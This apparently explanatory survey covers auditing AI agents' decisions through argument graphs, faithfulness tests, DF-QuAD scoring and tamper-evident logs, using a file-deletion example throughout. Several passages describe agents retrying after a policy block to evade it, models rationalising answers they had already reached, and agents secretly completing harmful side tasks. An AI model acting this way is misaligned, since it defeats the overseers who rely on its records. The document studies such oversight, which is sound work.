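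The agent's decision in the third row is not stable because D reverses it. The program can discover this before anyone counts the invoices, because it only has to try adding each fact that the rules mention. An officer who sees the result knows what to check. Even the last row would become unstable if the company added a rule accepting the accountant's copies, since those would justify deletion again.

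The test depends heavily on how the company has written its rules and facts. If no rule mentions a count, the program never tries adding one. The test also fails if the agent records "the invoices are in the archive" as a fact instead of deriving it from the log. Facts are indisputable in this system and additions must be consistent with them, so the program cannot test a case in which an invoice is missing, and it would report the mistaken deletion as stable. An agent should therefore record what it observed, such as an entry in a log, and leave the conclusion to a rule that other evidence can defeat.

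Governatori and colleagues also define a weaker test, in which the program adds only duties and permissions, such as those from another legal system. A decision can pass this test and still fail when somebody adds an ordinary fact like D.

### The cost of checking stability

Governatori and colleagues show that determining whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete in their logic, and Di Florio and colleagues show the same for argument graphs. A program can quickly compute the decision for any one set of facts, but the number of possible sets makes the problem hard. Each open question can be answered yes, answered no, or left unanswered, so 10 open questions give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and 20 give about 3.5 billion.

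A single set of facts that reverses the decision proves that an explanation is unstable, but there is generally no comparably short proof that an explanation is stable. The harder claims about argument graphs have the same asymmetry. Governatori and colleagues conclude that an automated system that settles a legal status by asking a user questions is not feasible in general without additional shortcuts, which they leave for later work.

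This is a worst-case result, and a company with a dozen open questions per decision could try every combination. For larger rule sets, it could test one additional fact at a time. That would find D, but it would miss any exception with two conditions. In the 2022 version of the credit example, people without a licence may engage in credit activities if they act for somebody else and that person has a licence. Neither fact makes a difference alone. So a company that tests one fact at a time can report that no single additional fact would reverse a decision, but not that the decision is stable.

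Rotolo and Sartor use similar changes to explain decisions. They look for a minimal change to the facts, rules or ranking that would remove support for the conclusion. In the deletion case, removing the export log would be enough, so a reviewer might check the archive. Removing the ranking of the archive exception above the retention rule would also be enough, so the reviewer might ask who decided on that ranking.

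### Combining the norms of several stakeholders

Conflicting company policies often come from different departments. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a moral advisor for cases where several stakeholders have a legitimate say. Each stakeholder supplies norms and the values behind them, and the advisor combines these into one argument graph.

In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The law requires the home to alert the police. Under the parents' norms, the home should alert them and not the police, and the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy. The teenager argues that the law doesn't apply to medical use, but an observation shows that the use is recreational. The graph has two preferred sets, one for alerting the police and one against.

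The advisor chooses between them by comparing their values, with legality ranked first and health last. One method favours alerting the police, because legality ranks above every value on the other side. Under another, the two sets of values tie because both include health, the lowest value. The ranking alone doesn't determine the result, so an auditor also needs to know which method the advisor used.

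The explanation therefore has three parts: the norms and observation that lead to the decision, the reason the advisor selected this set of arguments, and how the set counters each objection. Liao and colleagues suggest adding the sets that the advisor did not select, so that a reviewer could see the alternatives.

They take the ranking of values as given, and acknowledge that deciding on it may require another layer of argument. They also note that a stakeholder who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage. The same could happen in a company if one department writes its policy after reading the others'.

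*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) develops the approach further. One of the advisor's three methods combines the stakeholders' norms, because their joint expertise may resolve the dilemma. The advisor uses context-specific rules about which stakeholder takes precedence only if the other methods fail. In the graph, the three methods add arguments, add attacks or revise attacks.

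Combining norms could have helped in the deletion case. Finance may accept an export log as evidence, while IT knows that exports sometimes fail and requires a count. Adding IT's norm would give the agent a reason to question C. But the advisor would still need someone to count the invoices, because that norm doesn't supply the missing fact.

### Citing norms, principles and their order

*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) describes a system for designers of autonomous vehicles, who may have to justify a design before any accident happens. Each norm is linked to a legal or ethical principle, and the principles are ranked. An explanation lists the norms used in the winning argument and in an argument that defends it, the principles behind the two arguments' final steps, and how those principles rank.

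For example, a car carrying a passenger encounters a dog in the road. Braking hard could endanger the passenger, and swerving means hitting either a tree or a street lamp. The system chooses to hit the tree. It explains this choice by citing the norms that led to it and two principles: that citizens' safety comes first, and that an animal's life is worth more than property when the animal can be protected safely. It also states that the first principle outranks the second.

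Dispute trees leave this information out, because a ranking appears in a graph only as a missing arrow. The system also treats exceptions more strictly than ASPIC+, in which an undercut succeeds regardless of rank. Yu and Lu consider that rule groundless in legal contexts and require an exception to rely on a higher principle. The company would have to name a principle that justifies letting the archive exception defeat the retention rule, so an exception from a minor document could no longer disable the company's strongest rule unnoticed.

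The explanation can still omit the comparison that decided the case. The formal definition covers only accepted arguments, so the principle behind a rejected one may be left out. In another example, the system protects a passenger ahead of a pet dog, and the explanation cites the safety of citizens but no principle that favours the dog. An explanation of the deletion could likewise omit the principle behind the retention rule, and the auditor could not then check whether the company ranks that principle lower.

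The choice of the tree over the lamp depended on the manufacturer's preference for not damaging public property. The formal explanation leaves this preference out, and Yu and Lu say that the designer need not explain it in more detail because the law leaves room for discretion. The explanation may satisfy a regulator who only wants to know whether the choice was lawful, but an internal auditor would also want to know that a preference decided the choice, and whose preference it was.

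### What a dialogue adds to a stored record

*Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* describes dialogues that show users the steps within each argument, one inference at a time. A participant can claim something, offer grounds for it, identify a ground as a stored fact, state something contrary, or concede. In the deletion case, the agent would claim that the retention rule doesn't apply, offer the archive exception as its reason, and finally identify the export log as the underlying fact. The officer would learn that C depends on a log, which a dispute tree doesn't show because it represents C as a single node.

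This protocol also lets a participant contradict a stored fact, which van Berkel and Straßer's does not. The contradiction must also come from the stored knowledge, which may be inconsistent. If one database reported a complete export and another reported a missing invoice, the officer could use the second report to challenge the first.

A concession does not always settle the question. In the paper's example, a user asks whether Victor is a researcher. The proponent says yes, because Victor teaches a graduate course and must therefore be a full professor. The opponent objects that Victor is a teaching assistant, which would rule this out. The proponent replies that Victor teaches another course, so he is a lecturer and cannot be an assistant. The opponent concedes, but could have defended the opposite claim equally well from the same data, so the correct conclusion is only that Victor is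 *possibly* a researcher.

The main advantage of a dialogue over a fixed extract is that the reviewer chooses which objections to raise. An officer who has seen exports fail before can go straight to C and skip the rest of the graph. The dialogue still draws on the same stored arguments, however. *Dialogue-based Explanations* assumes that participants state every relevant point, but the relevant points are limited to those that can be derived from the stored knowledge. If D is absent and no rule mentions a count, the officer can examine every branch and get only correct answers even though the record is incomplete.

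The most useful question in the deletion case is whether anybody counted the invoices. Neither protocol supports this question, because both let participants challenge a claim but not ask what the agent did to check it. A company could add a language model so that officers can ask anything about the graph in ordinary English, but the model might give a plausible answer that has no basis in the record. Requiring every answer to cite a stored argument or fact would be safer. If there were no count to cite, the system would reply "the record contains no count", and the officer would know to count the invoices.

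## Whether the graph produced the decision

An explanatory dialogue can answer every question correctly from the stored arguments even if the agent deleted the file for some other reason. Whether the graph explains the agent's behaviour depends mainly on how the company has connected the two. There are three common designs:

- *Solver design*: a person or a language model writes the arguments, and a program computes the decision from the graph. ABDA-NL works this way.
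- *Scoring design*: a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each one a number for its strength. A formula combines the numbers into a decision.
- *Retrospective design*: a language model decides, and a model or program draws a graph afterwards.

A step is faithful by construction if the system has no other way to reach its result.

| Design | Faithful by construction | Not faithful by construction |
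|---|---|---|
| Solver | The step from the graph to the decision | The choice of arguments and attacks, if a model makes it |
| Scoring | The step from the scores to the decision | The choice of arguments, and the scores |
| Retrospective | Nothing | The whole link between graph and decision |

The solver design still has two gaps. A model that leans towards deletion for a bad reason, such as the order of the policies in its instructions, could write C and never look for D. The solver would then compute the decision from the graph, but the graph would not record why the model wrote those arguments. The agent may also be able to call the deletion tool without waiting for the solver. The company can prevent this by making the tool run only on the solver's result.

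In the retrospective design, several graphs may fit the same decision. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (Kotonya and Toni, 2024) defines an argumentative explanation as a set of arguments with attack and support relations that includes the model's prediction and parts of its input. The definition doesn't require the arguments to have caused the prediction. In the paper's example, a system rejects the claim that the King of the United States lives in the White House. The paper connects the same three arguments, about republics, presidents and official residences, in more than one way, and each version meets the definition. A reader can't tell which version, if any, matches how the system reached its verdict.

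### How argumentative language models score a claim

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced a scoring design that judges whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. A language model writes one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. In a larger version, it also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two.
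2. The model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The prompt asks how likely the argument is to be valid and encourages moderate scores when the model is unsure.
3. A formula called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. The system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

Let v₀ be the claim's base score, vₐ the combined strength of its attackers and vₛ the combined strength of its supporters. The final strength is:

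- v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if the attackers are stronger
- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if the supporters are stronger
- v₀ if the two sides are equal.

Several attackers with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on combine as 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, so two attackers at 0.5 count as one at 0.75. Supporters combine the same way. If an argument has attackers or supporters of its own, the program applies the formula to that argument first.

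Suppose the claim that the agent should delete the customer's file starts with a strength of 0.5. The supporting argument, from the privacy policy, scores 0.6, and the attacking argument, from the records policy, scores 0.8. The claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4, so the system rejects deletion. If the attacking argument scores only 0.5, the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.55, and the system accepts deletion.

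Anyone can check this arithmetic, but doing so doesn't show whether the 0.8 is justified. The company ranks the records policy above the privacy policy, and the score reflects that ranking only if the model took it into account. The score may also change between runs, because the experiments used a setting that adds randomness to the models' output. Small differences can change the result, because when the claim starts at 0.5, the stronger side wins however narrow its lead.

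Scores also change how a defence works. The next table adds argument C, that the invoices are in the archive, and then argument D, that one of them is missing.

| Arguments added | Final strength of the records-policy argument | Final strength of the claim | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.4 | Keep |
| C at 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.76 | Delete |
| C at 0.9, D at 0.9 | 0.728 | 0.436 | Keep |
| C at 0.9, D at 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.58 | Delete |

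In the last row, the system deletes the file even though its record contains the missing invoice. Under grounded semantics, D would defeat C outright because nothing attacks D. Here D only weakens C, by an amount that depends on the model's score. The experiments also stopped at two layers of arguments below the claim. C is in the second layer, so a system with that limit could not include D.

### When the model also scores the claim

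Freedman and colleagues tested versions in which every claim starts at 0.5 and versions in which the model sets the claim's starting score. Using the model's score usually made the system more accurate. On medical claims, GPT-4o with one layer of arguments was right 74% of the time when claims started at 0.5 and 83% of the time when it set the starting score. When simply asked whether each claim was true, it was right 85% of the time.

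However, the model can influence the decision without giving an argument if it scores the claim itself. If it gives the deletion claim a starting score of 0.9, the original supporter at 0.6 and attacker at 0.8 result in a final strength of 0.72. The system then deletes the file even though the argument against deletion is stronger.

In the paper's opening example, the model's starting score for the claim seems to have affected the result more than the arguments did. The claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works, with a supporter at 0.85, an attacker at 0.70 and a final strength of 0.75. From a neutral starting score of 0.5, DF-QuAD would give 0.575. For the result to be 0.75, the model must have given the claim a starting score of about 0.71, so the two arguments raised it by only 0.04. A company that wants the arguments to account for the decision should use the neutral starting score,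 even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

Freedman and colleagues compare their explanations to a decision tree, whose rules are exactly what the program computes. The comparison holds for the formula, but the language model writes new arguments and scores for each case, whereas a decision tree applies the same rules to every case. The model could produce arguments and scores that fit an answer it had already reached, and the accuracy results can't show whether it does.

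### Contesting one decision or all of them

A decision is *contestable* if people can challenge the reasoning behind it and have the system revise the result. Freedman and colleagues prove that, with DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the score of an argument on the other side never increases it. The same holds for adding arguments. In one of their examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an opposing argument with a score of 0.9. If a user noticed the fallacy and lowered the argument's score to 0.5, the system would accept the claim.

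The guarantee covers the direction of a change but not its size, so a correction may have no effect. For example, if one attacker has a strength of 1, lowering the others' strengths changes nothing because the combined strength stays at 1.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application for making these corrections. Users can move a slider to change an argument's score, add attackers and supporters, or upload documents for the model to draw on. An officer who had counted the invoices could add D, and the program would recompute the decision. The correction applies only to that case, though. When the next customer asks for deletion, the model writes a new set of arguments and may make the same mistake.

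*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, in which a language model reads the policy documents once and builds a general graph for each possible decision. Each argument in a graph has a condition for when it applies. For a new case, the model only extracts the facts. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold and computes the result with DF-QuAD. A correction to a general graph therefore affects every later decision that uses the corrected part.

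This also limits the model's ability to tailor its arguments to a preferred answer, since it writes and scores them before it sees the case. The model could still skew the facts it extracts from the case.

Dejl, Williams and Toni tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They created 360 fictional patients, considered nine treatments for each, and took the correct recommendations from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. They ran ArgEval with two language models, and it matched between 44% and 88% of the 3,240 recommendations, depending on the model and settings. The same models matched 88% and 86% when the researchers simply asked them to score each treatment.

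The researchers then took a version with a match rate of 80.1% and corrected it using the case of one patient, for whom it had ranked surgery and an unsuitable course of radiotherapy above a suitable drug. They adjusted some scores in the radiotherapy graph. The arguments about surgery were sound, but the model had not recognised that the reasons against operating applied to a tumour in that part of the brain, so the researchers clarified the descriptions of two facts it had to extract. The match rate rose to 87.8%, which meant about 250 more correct recommendations.

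That is a large gain from reviewing a single case, but it put ArgEval only about three recommendations ahead of asking the same model directly. The researchers also chose the version and the patient. A mistaken correction would spread as widely as a correct one. If an officer lowered the score of the records-policy argument to fix one customer's case, the company might start deleting other customers' invoices.

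*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for this approach. It proposes that a language model write the arguments, each linked to its source text, and that a solver evaluate them. When someone changes an argument, the solver recomputes the whole graph. For example, if a system recommends a drug and a physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, the recommendation may change to an alternative. The paper contrasts this with explaining a decision after a system has made it.

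The case is strong for the solver and scoring designs, where an edited graph determines the new result. In the retrospective design, editing the graph changes only the explanation. Vasileiou and colleagues also leave open whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than doing the work without the system, and how to keep people from relying on the system too much.

### ArgRE and its "transparent overlay"

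Some systems don't fit into one design. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which five language-model agents negotiate software requirements. Each agent defends a concern such as safety or efficiency, and a coordinator revises the requirement in response to their criticisms. In one example, the safety agent for a self-driving car proposes allowing 500 milliseconds to combine and verify sensor readings, but the efficiency agent objects that only 30 are available. After three rounds, they agree on a fast check within 30 milliseconds, a slower one that runs separately for anomalies, and a fallback.

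After the negotiation, a language model extracts arguments from the log, and fixed rules add the attacks between them. A critique attacks the proposal it criticises, and a refined proposal attacks both the version it replaces and the critique it answers. A solver then accepts or rejects each argument. A final refinement that nobody criticises has no attackers, so the solver accepts it, and would do so even if the efficiency agent had given in for a bad reason.

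Cheng and colleagues compared ArgRE with a version that has no argumentation layer and combines requirements by priority instead.

| Measure | With the layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to the agents' initial requirements | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Coverage of the applicable clauses in technical standards | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| Raters' score for how well the decisions were justified, out of 5 | 4.32 | 3.07 |
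| Average running time | 140 seconds | 55 seconds |

They call the layer a "transparent overlay" because it adds a traceable justification without distorting what the agents negotiated. If the layer had no effect on the outcome, the graph would only describe decisions the agents had already made. It would then belong to the retrospective design, and a reviewer couldn't use it to learn what caused those decisions.

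The other results suggest that the layer has some effect. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to the solver, which drops requirements that lack a complete defence. The difference in coverage wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.068), but 13 of the 34 requirements that raters saw from the version without the layer were absent from ArgRE's output. The equal similarity scores don't contradict this, because two systems can keep different requirements and still have the same average. The solver therefore seems to filter requirements, and the graph can explain why one was dropped but not why the agents proposed or agreed to it.

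The self-driving example also includes a decision that doesn't follow from the graph alone. The solver accepts the final design. It also accepts the original 500-millisecond proposal, because both of that proposal's attackers have been defeated and the final design doesn't attack it directly. The figure leaves the old proposal out of the accepted set, although the text includes it. A later step merges the old proposal into the final design because the two overlap in meaning. A reviewer who recomputed the labels would find an accepted requirement that the system didn't keep as a separate goal, and the graph wouldn't show why.

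The higher score for justification is weak evidence about what caused the decisions. Three raters saw the graph and a written trace for ArgRE's requirements but only a bare list for the other version's, so almost any explanation might have raised the score. The raters also agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement). On average, ArgRE could provide a complete trace for only 40.9% of the requirements it accepted.

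ArgRE lets a reviewer remove an attack and rerun the solver in under a second, without repeating the negotiation. This shows whether the solver's answer depends on the attack. To find out whether the agents would have agreed on something else without it, the reviewer would have to rerun the negotiation.

### Testing a graph by changing it

The most direct way to test whether a graph drives a decision is to change an argument, keep everything else the same and rerun the system. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reviews related tests of models' written reasoning. Researchers have edited the reasoning, planted hints to see whether the model mentions them, removed the knowledge behind a step from the model, and suppressed concepts inside it. Editing the reasoning is the most practical of these tests for an audit because a company can do it without access to the model's internals.

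Editing the graph shouldn't always change the decision. In the extended deletion record, for example, the archive (C) and the accountant's copies (E) each answer the records policy, and F concerns the newsletter.

| Change | Decision that follows from the graph | What a different decision suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove C | Delete, because E still answers B | The agent ignored E |
| Remove C and E | Keep | The agent had another reason to delete |
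| Reverse C and remove E, so that the invoices are in neither place | Keep | The same |
| Remove F | Delete | Something irrelevant influenced the agent |
| Swap the order of the two policies | Delete | The order influenced the agent |

The first change should leave the decision the same, so a company that tried only that change might wrongly conclude that the graph had no influence. The company should also run each test several times, because a model's output can vary even when nothing is edited, and use a copy of the system that can't delete real files.

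The design determines what to edit. In the solver design, edits to the graph will always have the predicted effect, so the useful tests change what the model sees before it writes the graph. If swapping the order of the policies makes the model leave out C, the order influenced the decision through the graph. In the retrospective design, the agent decides before the graph exists, so the company can instead change the facts behind the graph, for example by removing the archive record, and see whether the agent still deletes the file.

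### What happens when researchers edit a model's reasoning

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran tests of this kind on 12 models and four tasks. In each task, the model writes an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, and then gives a decision that follows from it by a fixed rule. When grading chemistry homework, for instance, the model marks each rubric item as true or false, and the grade is the sum of the points. The researchers changed some items and asked for the grade again.

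They measured how often a decision matched the model's own structure, and how often it matched both before and after the edit. On the fact-checking task, the first measure averaged about 72% and the second 49%. The average gap between the two measures was 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. Agreement between a decision and the reasoning beside it is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning produced the decision.

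More capable models weren't always more faithful. In a code-tracing task, the largest model's answer matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models work out the answer directly from the code. An agent that can see the policies and the customer's file could bypass an argument graph in the same way.

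Stronger instructions didn't reliably help. Telling one model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth raised its score on the stricter measure from 52% to 63% for chemistry grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% for fact-checking. Training the model to follow edits raised the grading score to 73%. On fact-checking, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the score on the stricter measure around 30%, so a model can become much more accurate without becoming more responsive to corrections.

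The most effective remedy was to let an external tool compute the decision from the structure, which in most cases reduced the gap to less than three percentage points. This result supports the solver design, but it doesn't show that the models had filled in the checklists for good reasons. The tests used open models with any built-in reasoning mode turned off, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

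Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), a model wrote down a graph of possible causes and effects before answering a question about them. When the researchers replaced the graph with a different valid one, the answer changed accordingly. The model nearly always read valid graphs correctly, and most of its errors came from failing to write a usable graph. But on questions about family relationships, it did better with ordinary prose. A graph in a fixed format can evidently guide a model's answer, at least when the model can read the answer off the graph.

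Even a successful edit can overstate how much the original decision depended on an argument. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had two small models follow chains of facts about made-up names and write down each step. They then either edited the text of a step or left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activity at that step with activity from a run in which the step had a different answer.

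With the larger model, editing the text produced the predicted final answer in 88.2% of cases, and the internal change did so in 76.9%. The text edits may have scored higher because a model can respond to the edited text even if its original answer didn't depend on that step. The smaller model's written steps mattered less in longer problems. The internal change had the predicted effect in 68% of two-step problems but only 30% of six-step problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating results from text edits as upper bounds. Their models and task were simple, so a company shouldn't use these percentages to adjust its own test results.

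A model may also respond to an argument without weighing it properly. In *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), seven models answered multiple-choice questions and then read an argument for a wrong option. Depending on the model, they abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points. This could matter for an agent that rereads its own stored arguments before acting.

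A company should therefore include bad arguments in its tests. If the agent keeps a file when D is added, it may have done so because the archive is incomplete. If it also keeps the file when the added argument is only that invoices are important, it probably follows whatever objection it read last.

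## What has to be logged besides the graph

To rerun a decision with one argument changed, a company needs to know which policies, facts and software the agent used the first time. An argument graph contains little of this. In the deletion case, the graph shows that C relied on the invoices being in the archive, but not where the agent learned this, where else it looked, or what it did once the solver had accepted A. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that an agent's records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

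### Five conditions for an auditable decision

*Action recoverability* means that the log has enough detail to reconstruct each action that matters to a policy. If an entry shows only that the agent called the deletion tool, an auditor can't tell which file it deleted or whether it also deleted the attachments.

*Lifecycle coverage* extends this to what happened around the action, including retries, approvals and handovers between agents. In Nian and colleagues' example, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the content, and a person approves the second version. Without a record of the first attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was evading the policy. The deletion agent could also have tried to delete the file, been refused because of the recent invoices, and only then added C. Its final graph would look the same as one it had written before trying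 anything.

*Policy checkability* means that a program can determine from the log whether the agent followed a given rule. Suppose the company requires agents to compare the invoices in the customer file with those in the archive before relying on the archive exception. The log must then contain both lists of invoice numbers, or the program can't decide whether the agent complied. This condition covers only rules that a program can apply mechanically, not questions such as whether the archive exception was a sensible policy.

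*Responsibility attribution* means logging everyone and everything that contributed to the action. In the deletion case, the chain might run from the customer to the agent, then to a lookup tool, and then to the export service that lost an invoice. If the log includes only the agent, the company may replace the agent while the export service keeps losing invoices.

*Evidence integrity* means that nobody can alter the log unnoticed. The other four conditions depend on it, because a complete and detailed log is of little use if someone could have rewritten it.

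Nian and colleagues attach measures to each condition, such as the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and let each organisation set its own thresholds. But a log with 99 of an agent's 100 relevant actions would pass a 95% threshold even if the missing action was a serious one, such as a deletion.

### The fields to record

Applied to the deletion case, the conditions lead to a list like this:

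| Field | Example | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, formal rules and ranking, with versions | Privacy policy version 4, records policy version 7 | Check the graph against the rules in force that day |
| Facts, with source and time | Export log, read at 09:14: "export completed" | Trace C to its evidence |
| Searches and their results, including empty ones | Search for recent invoices: three found | See what the agent looked for |
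| Graph and semantics | A, B and C, under grounded semantics | Recompute the labels |
| Model and solver versions, settings and instructions | The exact model release and the order of the policies | Rerun the decision |
| Attempts and refusals | First deletion attempt blocked | Spot arguments added after a refusal |
| Action taken | File number, time and the tool's response | Compare the action with the decision |
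| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what they saw | Assign responsibility |

The versions matter because a graph that cites only "the records policy" points to the policy's current text. The times matter because C could have been true when the agent deleted the file and false a month later, if somebody cleared out the archive in between. The approval entry should include the extract that the approver read, because a manager who saw only a minimal explanation, with C as the single reason, approved something different from a manager who saw the whole graph.

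In this case, a log that contains a full copy of the customer's file would leave the company holding the data it was supposed to delete. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how an organisation collects, keeps and redacts evidence. The company could log only the invoice numbers and the few facts the agent used. It has to choose what to log before the deletion, because investigators can't later add a field that was never recorded.

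### How a search log exposes the missing invoice

The record of searches is the most useful of these fields for finding D. Suppose the agent's log reads as follows:

| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Search the customer file for recent invoices | Invoices 1041, 1042 and 1043 |
| 09:14:05 | Read the export log for this customer | "Export completed" |
| 09:14:09 | Run the solver on A, B and C | A accepted |
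| 09:14:10 | Delete the customer file | Completed |

The graph contains an argument that the invoices are in the archive, but according to the log the agent never opened the archive. An officer can notice this without suspecting any particular invoice, by checking whether the search behind each premise could have established that premise. A message that the export finished is weak evidence that all three invoices arrived.

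The log can also distinguish between situations that produce the same three-argument graph:

| Archive search in the log | What the officer can conclude |
|---|---|
| None, and the log is complete | Nobody looked for D |
| Returned two of the three invoices | The agent had the evidence for D and left it out |
| Returned all three invoices | C had support at the time, so D arose later or the archive's index was wrong |
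| Recorded without its results | The log cannot settle the matter |

The second row is the most serious for the company because the agent either overlooked or suppressed a discrepancy in front of it. A program could find such cases by comparing the two lists of invoice numbers, even if the agent wrote no argument about them.

The first row depends on the log being complete. Nian and colleagues point out that a gap can mean either that a step didn't happen or that nobody recorded it. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but regard the problem as unsolved. Routing every tool call through one checkpoint would make the log more complete. They report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each call before it runs, applies the organisation's policies and records the outcome. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set,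 and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The checkpoint would still miss information that reaches the model without a call, such as documents in its instructions, so the company should also store the model's full input.

Reconstructing events afterwards is a poor substitute for logging them. Nian and colleagues' method hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor without logs can identify which agent wrote each part. In the main tests, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. The company could use it to find out which of several agents had written C, but not what the archive would have returned if one of them had searched it.

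A search log also makes the open-ended task of finding missing arguments easier. A company has a limited number of databases and registers, so a program can list those the agent never consulted. If the legal department's register of preservation orders is on that list, the officer knows to look there, even if no rule about such orders exists. The method is weaker within a single source, because an agent may have searched the right register under the wrong customer number.

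### What chained hashes prove

Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, people can only add entries, not delete or reorder them, but the content of each entry isn't cryptographically tied to the rest. The two highest levels use hashes and digital signatures.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same record always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record that gives it too. In a chained log, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. If eₙ is the nth entry and H the hash function, then

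hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Suppose an employee later edits the 09:14:05 entry to show a count of the archive. The entry's hash no longer matches the stored one. If the employee replaces the stored hash, the next entry fails the check, and so on to the end of the log.

An employee who controls the entire log can recompute every hash after the edit, which leaves the chain consistent. Cutting off the last few entries also leaves it consistent. The company can guard against both by regularly giving the latest hash to somebody outside the team, such as its external auditor. At the highest level, the system also signs entries with a secret key, so outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system. Whoever holds the key can still sign a false entry, so the agent's operators shouldn't hold it alone. Aegis uses both chained hashes and signatures, so the 8.3 milliseconds include the time this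 protection takes.

Even perfect tamper protection proves only that an entry has not changed since the system wrote it. If the agent read the export log and wrongly recorded "all invoices are in the archive", the chain preserves that false statement exactly. Likewise, neither protecting the graph nor certifying that its labels are correct proves that the statements in it are true.

Sterling (2026) draws this boundary explicitly in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*. In this design, agents can only propose changes, and a central component accepts a change if it preserves a list of fixed conditions. For example, a condition might keep total spending below $100,000, which two agents acting separately could break by spending $45,000 and $60,000 at the same moment. The component records every decision in a log that nobody can erase. An acceptance comes with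 proof that the conditions hold, and a refusal names the condition that the proposal would have broken. Sterling proves that every decision enters the log faithfully, but the proof does not cover whether information from outside the system was recorded faithfully or whether the conditions express the real policy correctly. The guarantee would not cover D, because D is information from outside the system. The logged refusals would still help an auditor by showing whether the agent added C only after an earlier proposal had failed.

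*Distributed Argumentation Technology* (Yu, 2023) proposes storing the arguments themselves on a distributed ledger, a record, such as a blockchain, that many participants hold in identical copies. The proposed tool, IHiBO, is meant for cases where people need to trust a decision without trusting a single record-keeper, and Yu applies it to managing investment funds. Secretly changing a record is much harder on a distributed ledger than in a company's own database, but the ledger cannot check whether an argument was true when it was entered. Because the ledger is designed to be permanent, it is also a poor place for data that a former customer may ask to have deleted. The company could put only the hash of each graph on the ledger and keep the graph itself elsewhere.

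### Checking old decisions against new policies

A company may want to check past decisions against a rule it adopted later. After discovering the missing invoice, for example, it might ask how many other files its agents deleted without a count. The argument graphs are a poor source for the answer because each agent built its graph around the policies it knew at the time. The full logs contain more information, but rereading them for every new rule takes a lot of work.

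*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that avoids rereading the full log for each policy. A language model reads the log of an agent's run once, without seeing any policy, and writes a short factual summary called a ledger. It is instructed to leave out judgments. Later, another model receives one policy and the ledger, without the original log, and decides whether the agent broke the policy. Because the first model hasn't seen the policy, it can't slant the summary towards an expected verdict.

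The experiment used 900 runs from three agent benchmarks. In 150 of them the agent had secretly completed a harmful side task, and most of the others involved customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. Scripts computed the correct verdicts from the results of the agents' tool calls. The eight sets of policies ranged from bans on a single action to rules that combine several facts.

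With the same 12-billion-parameter model as the reader, ledgers in ordinary prose gave significantly more accurate results than the full logs on four of the eight sets, with no significant difference on the other four. The table covers the policies that combine several facts, on the benchmark with hidden side tasks. The score is the chance that the reader rates a run that broke the policy as more suspicious than one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

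| What the reader received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ledger in prose | 0.777 |
| Ledger with seven fixed sections | 0.705 |
| Full log, same model | 0.706 |
| Full log, larger model (31 billion parameters) | 0.713 |
| List of facts extracted by fixed rules | 0.624 |

Most of the gain came from one policy, which banned emails to anyone the user hadn't mentioned. On that policy, the same model scored 0.840 with the prose ledger and 0.591 with the full log. On a different benchmark, the larger model did better with the full log when it had to count orders and add up payments. Extraction by fixed rules was best for some bans on single actions, but that comparison wasn't entirely even because the rules had access to details missing from the models' version of the logs.

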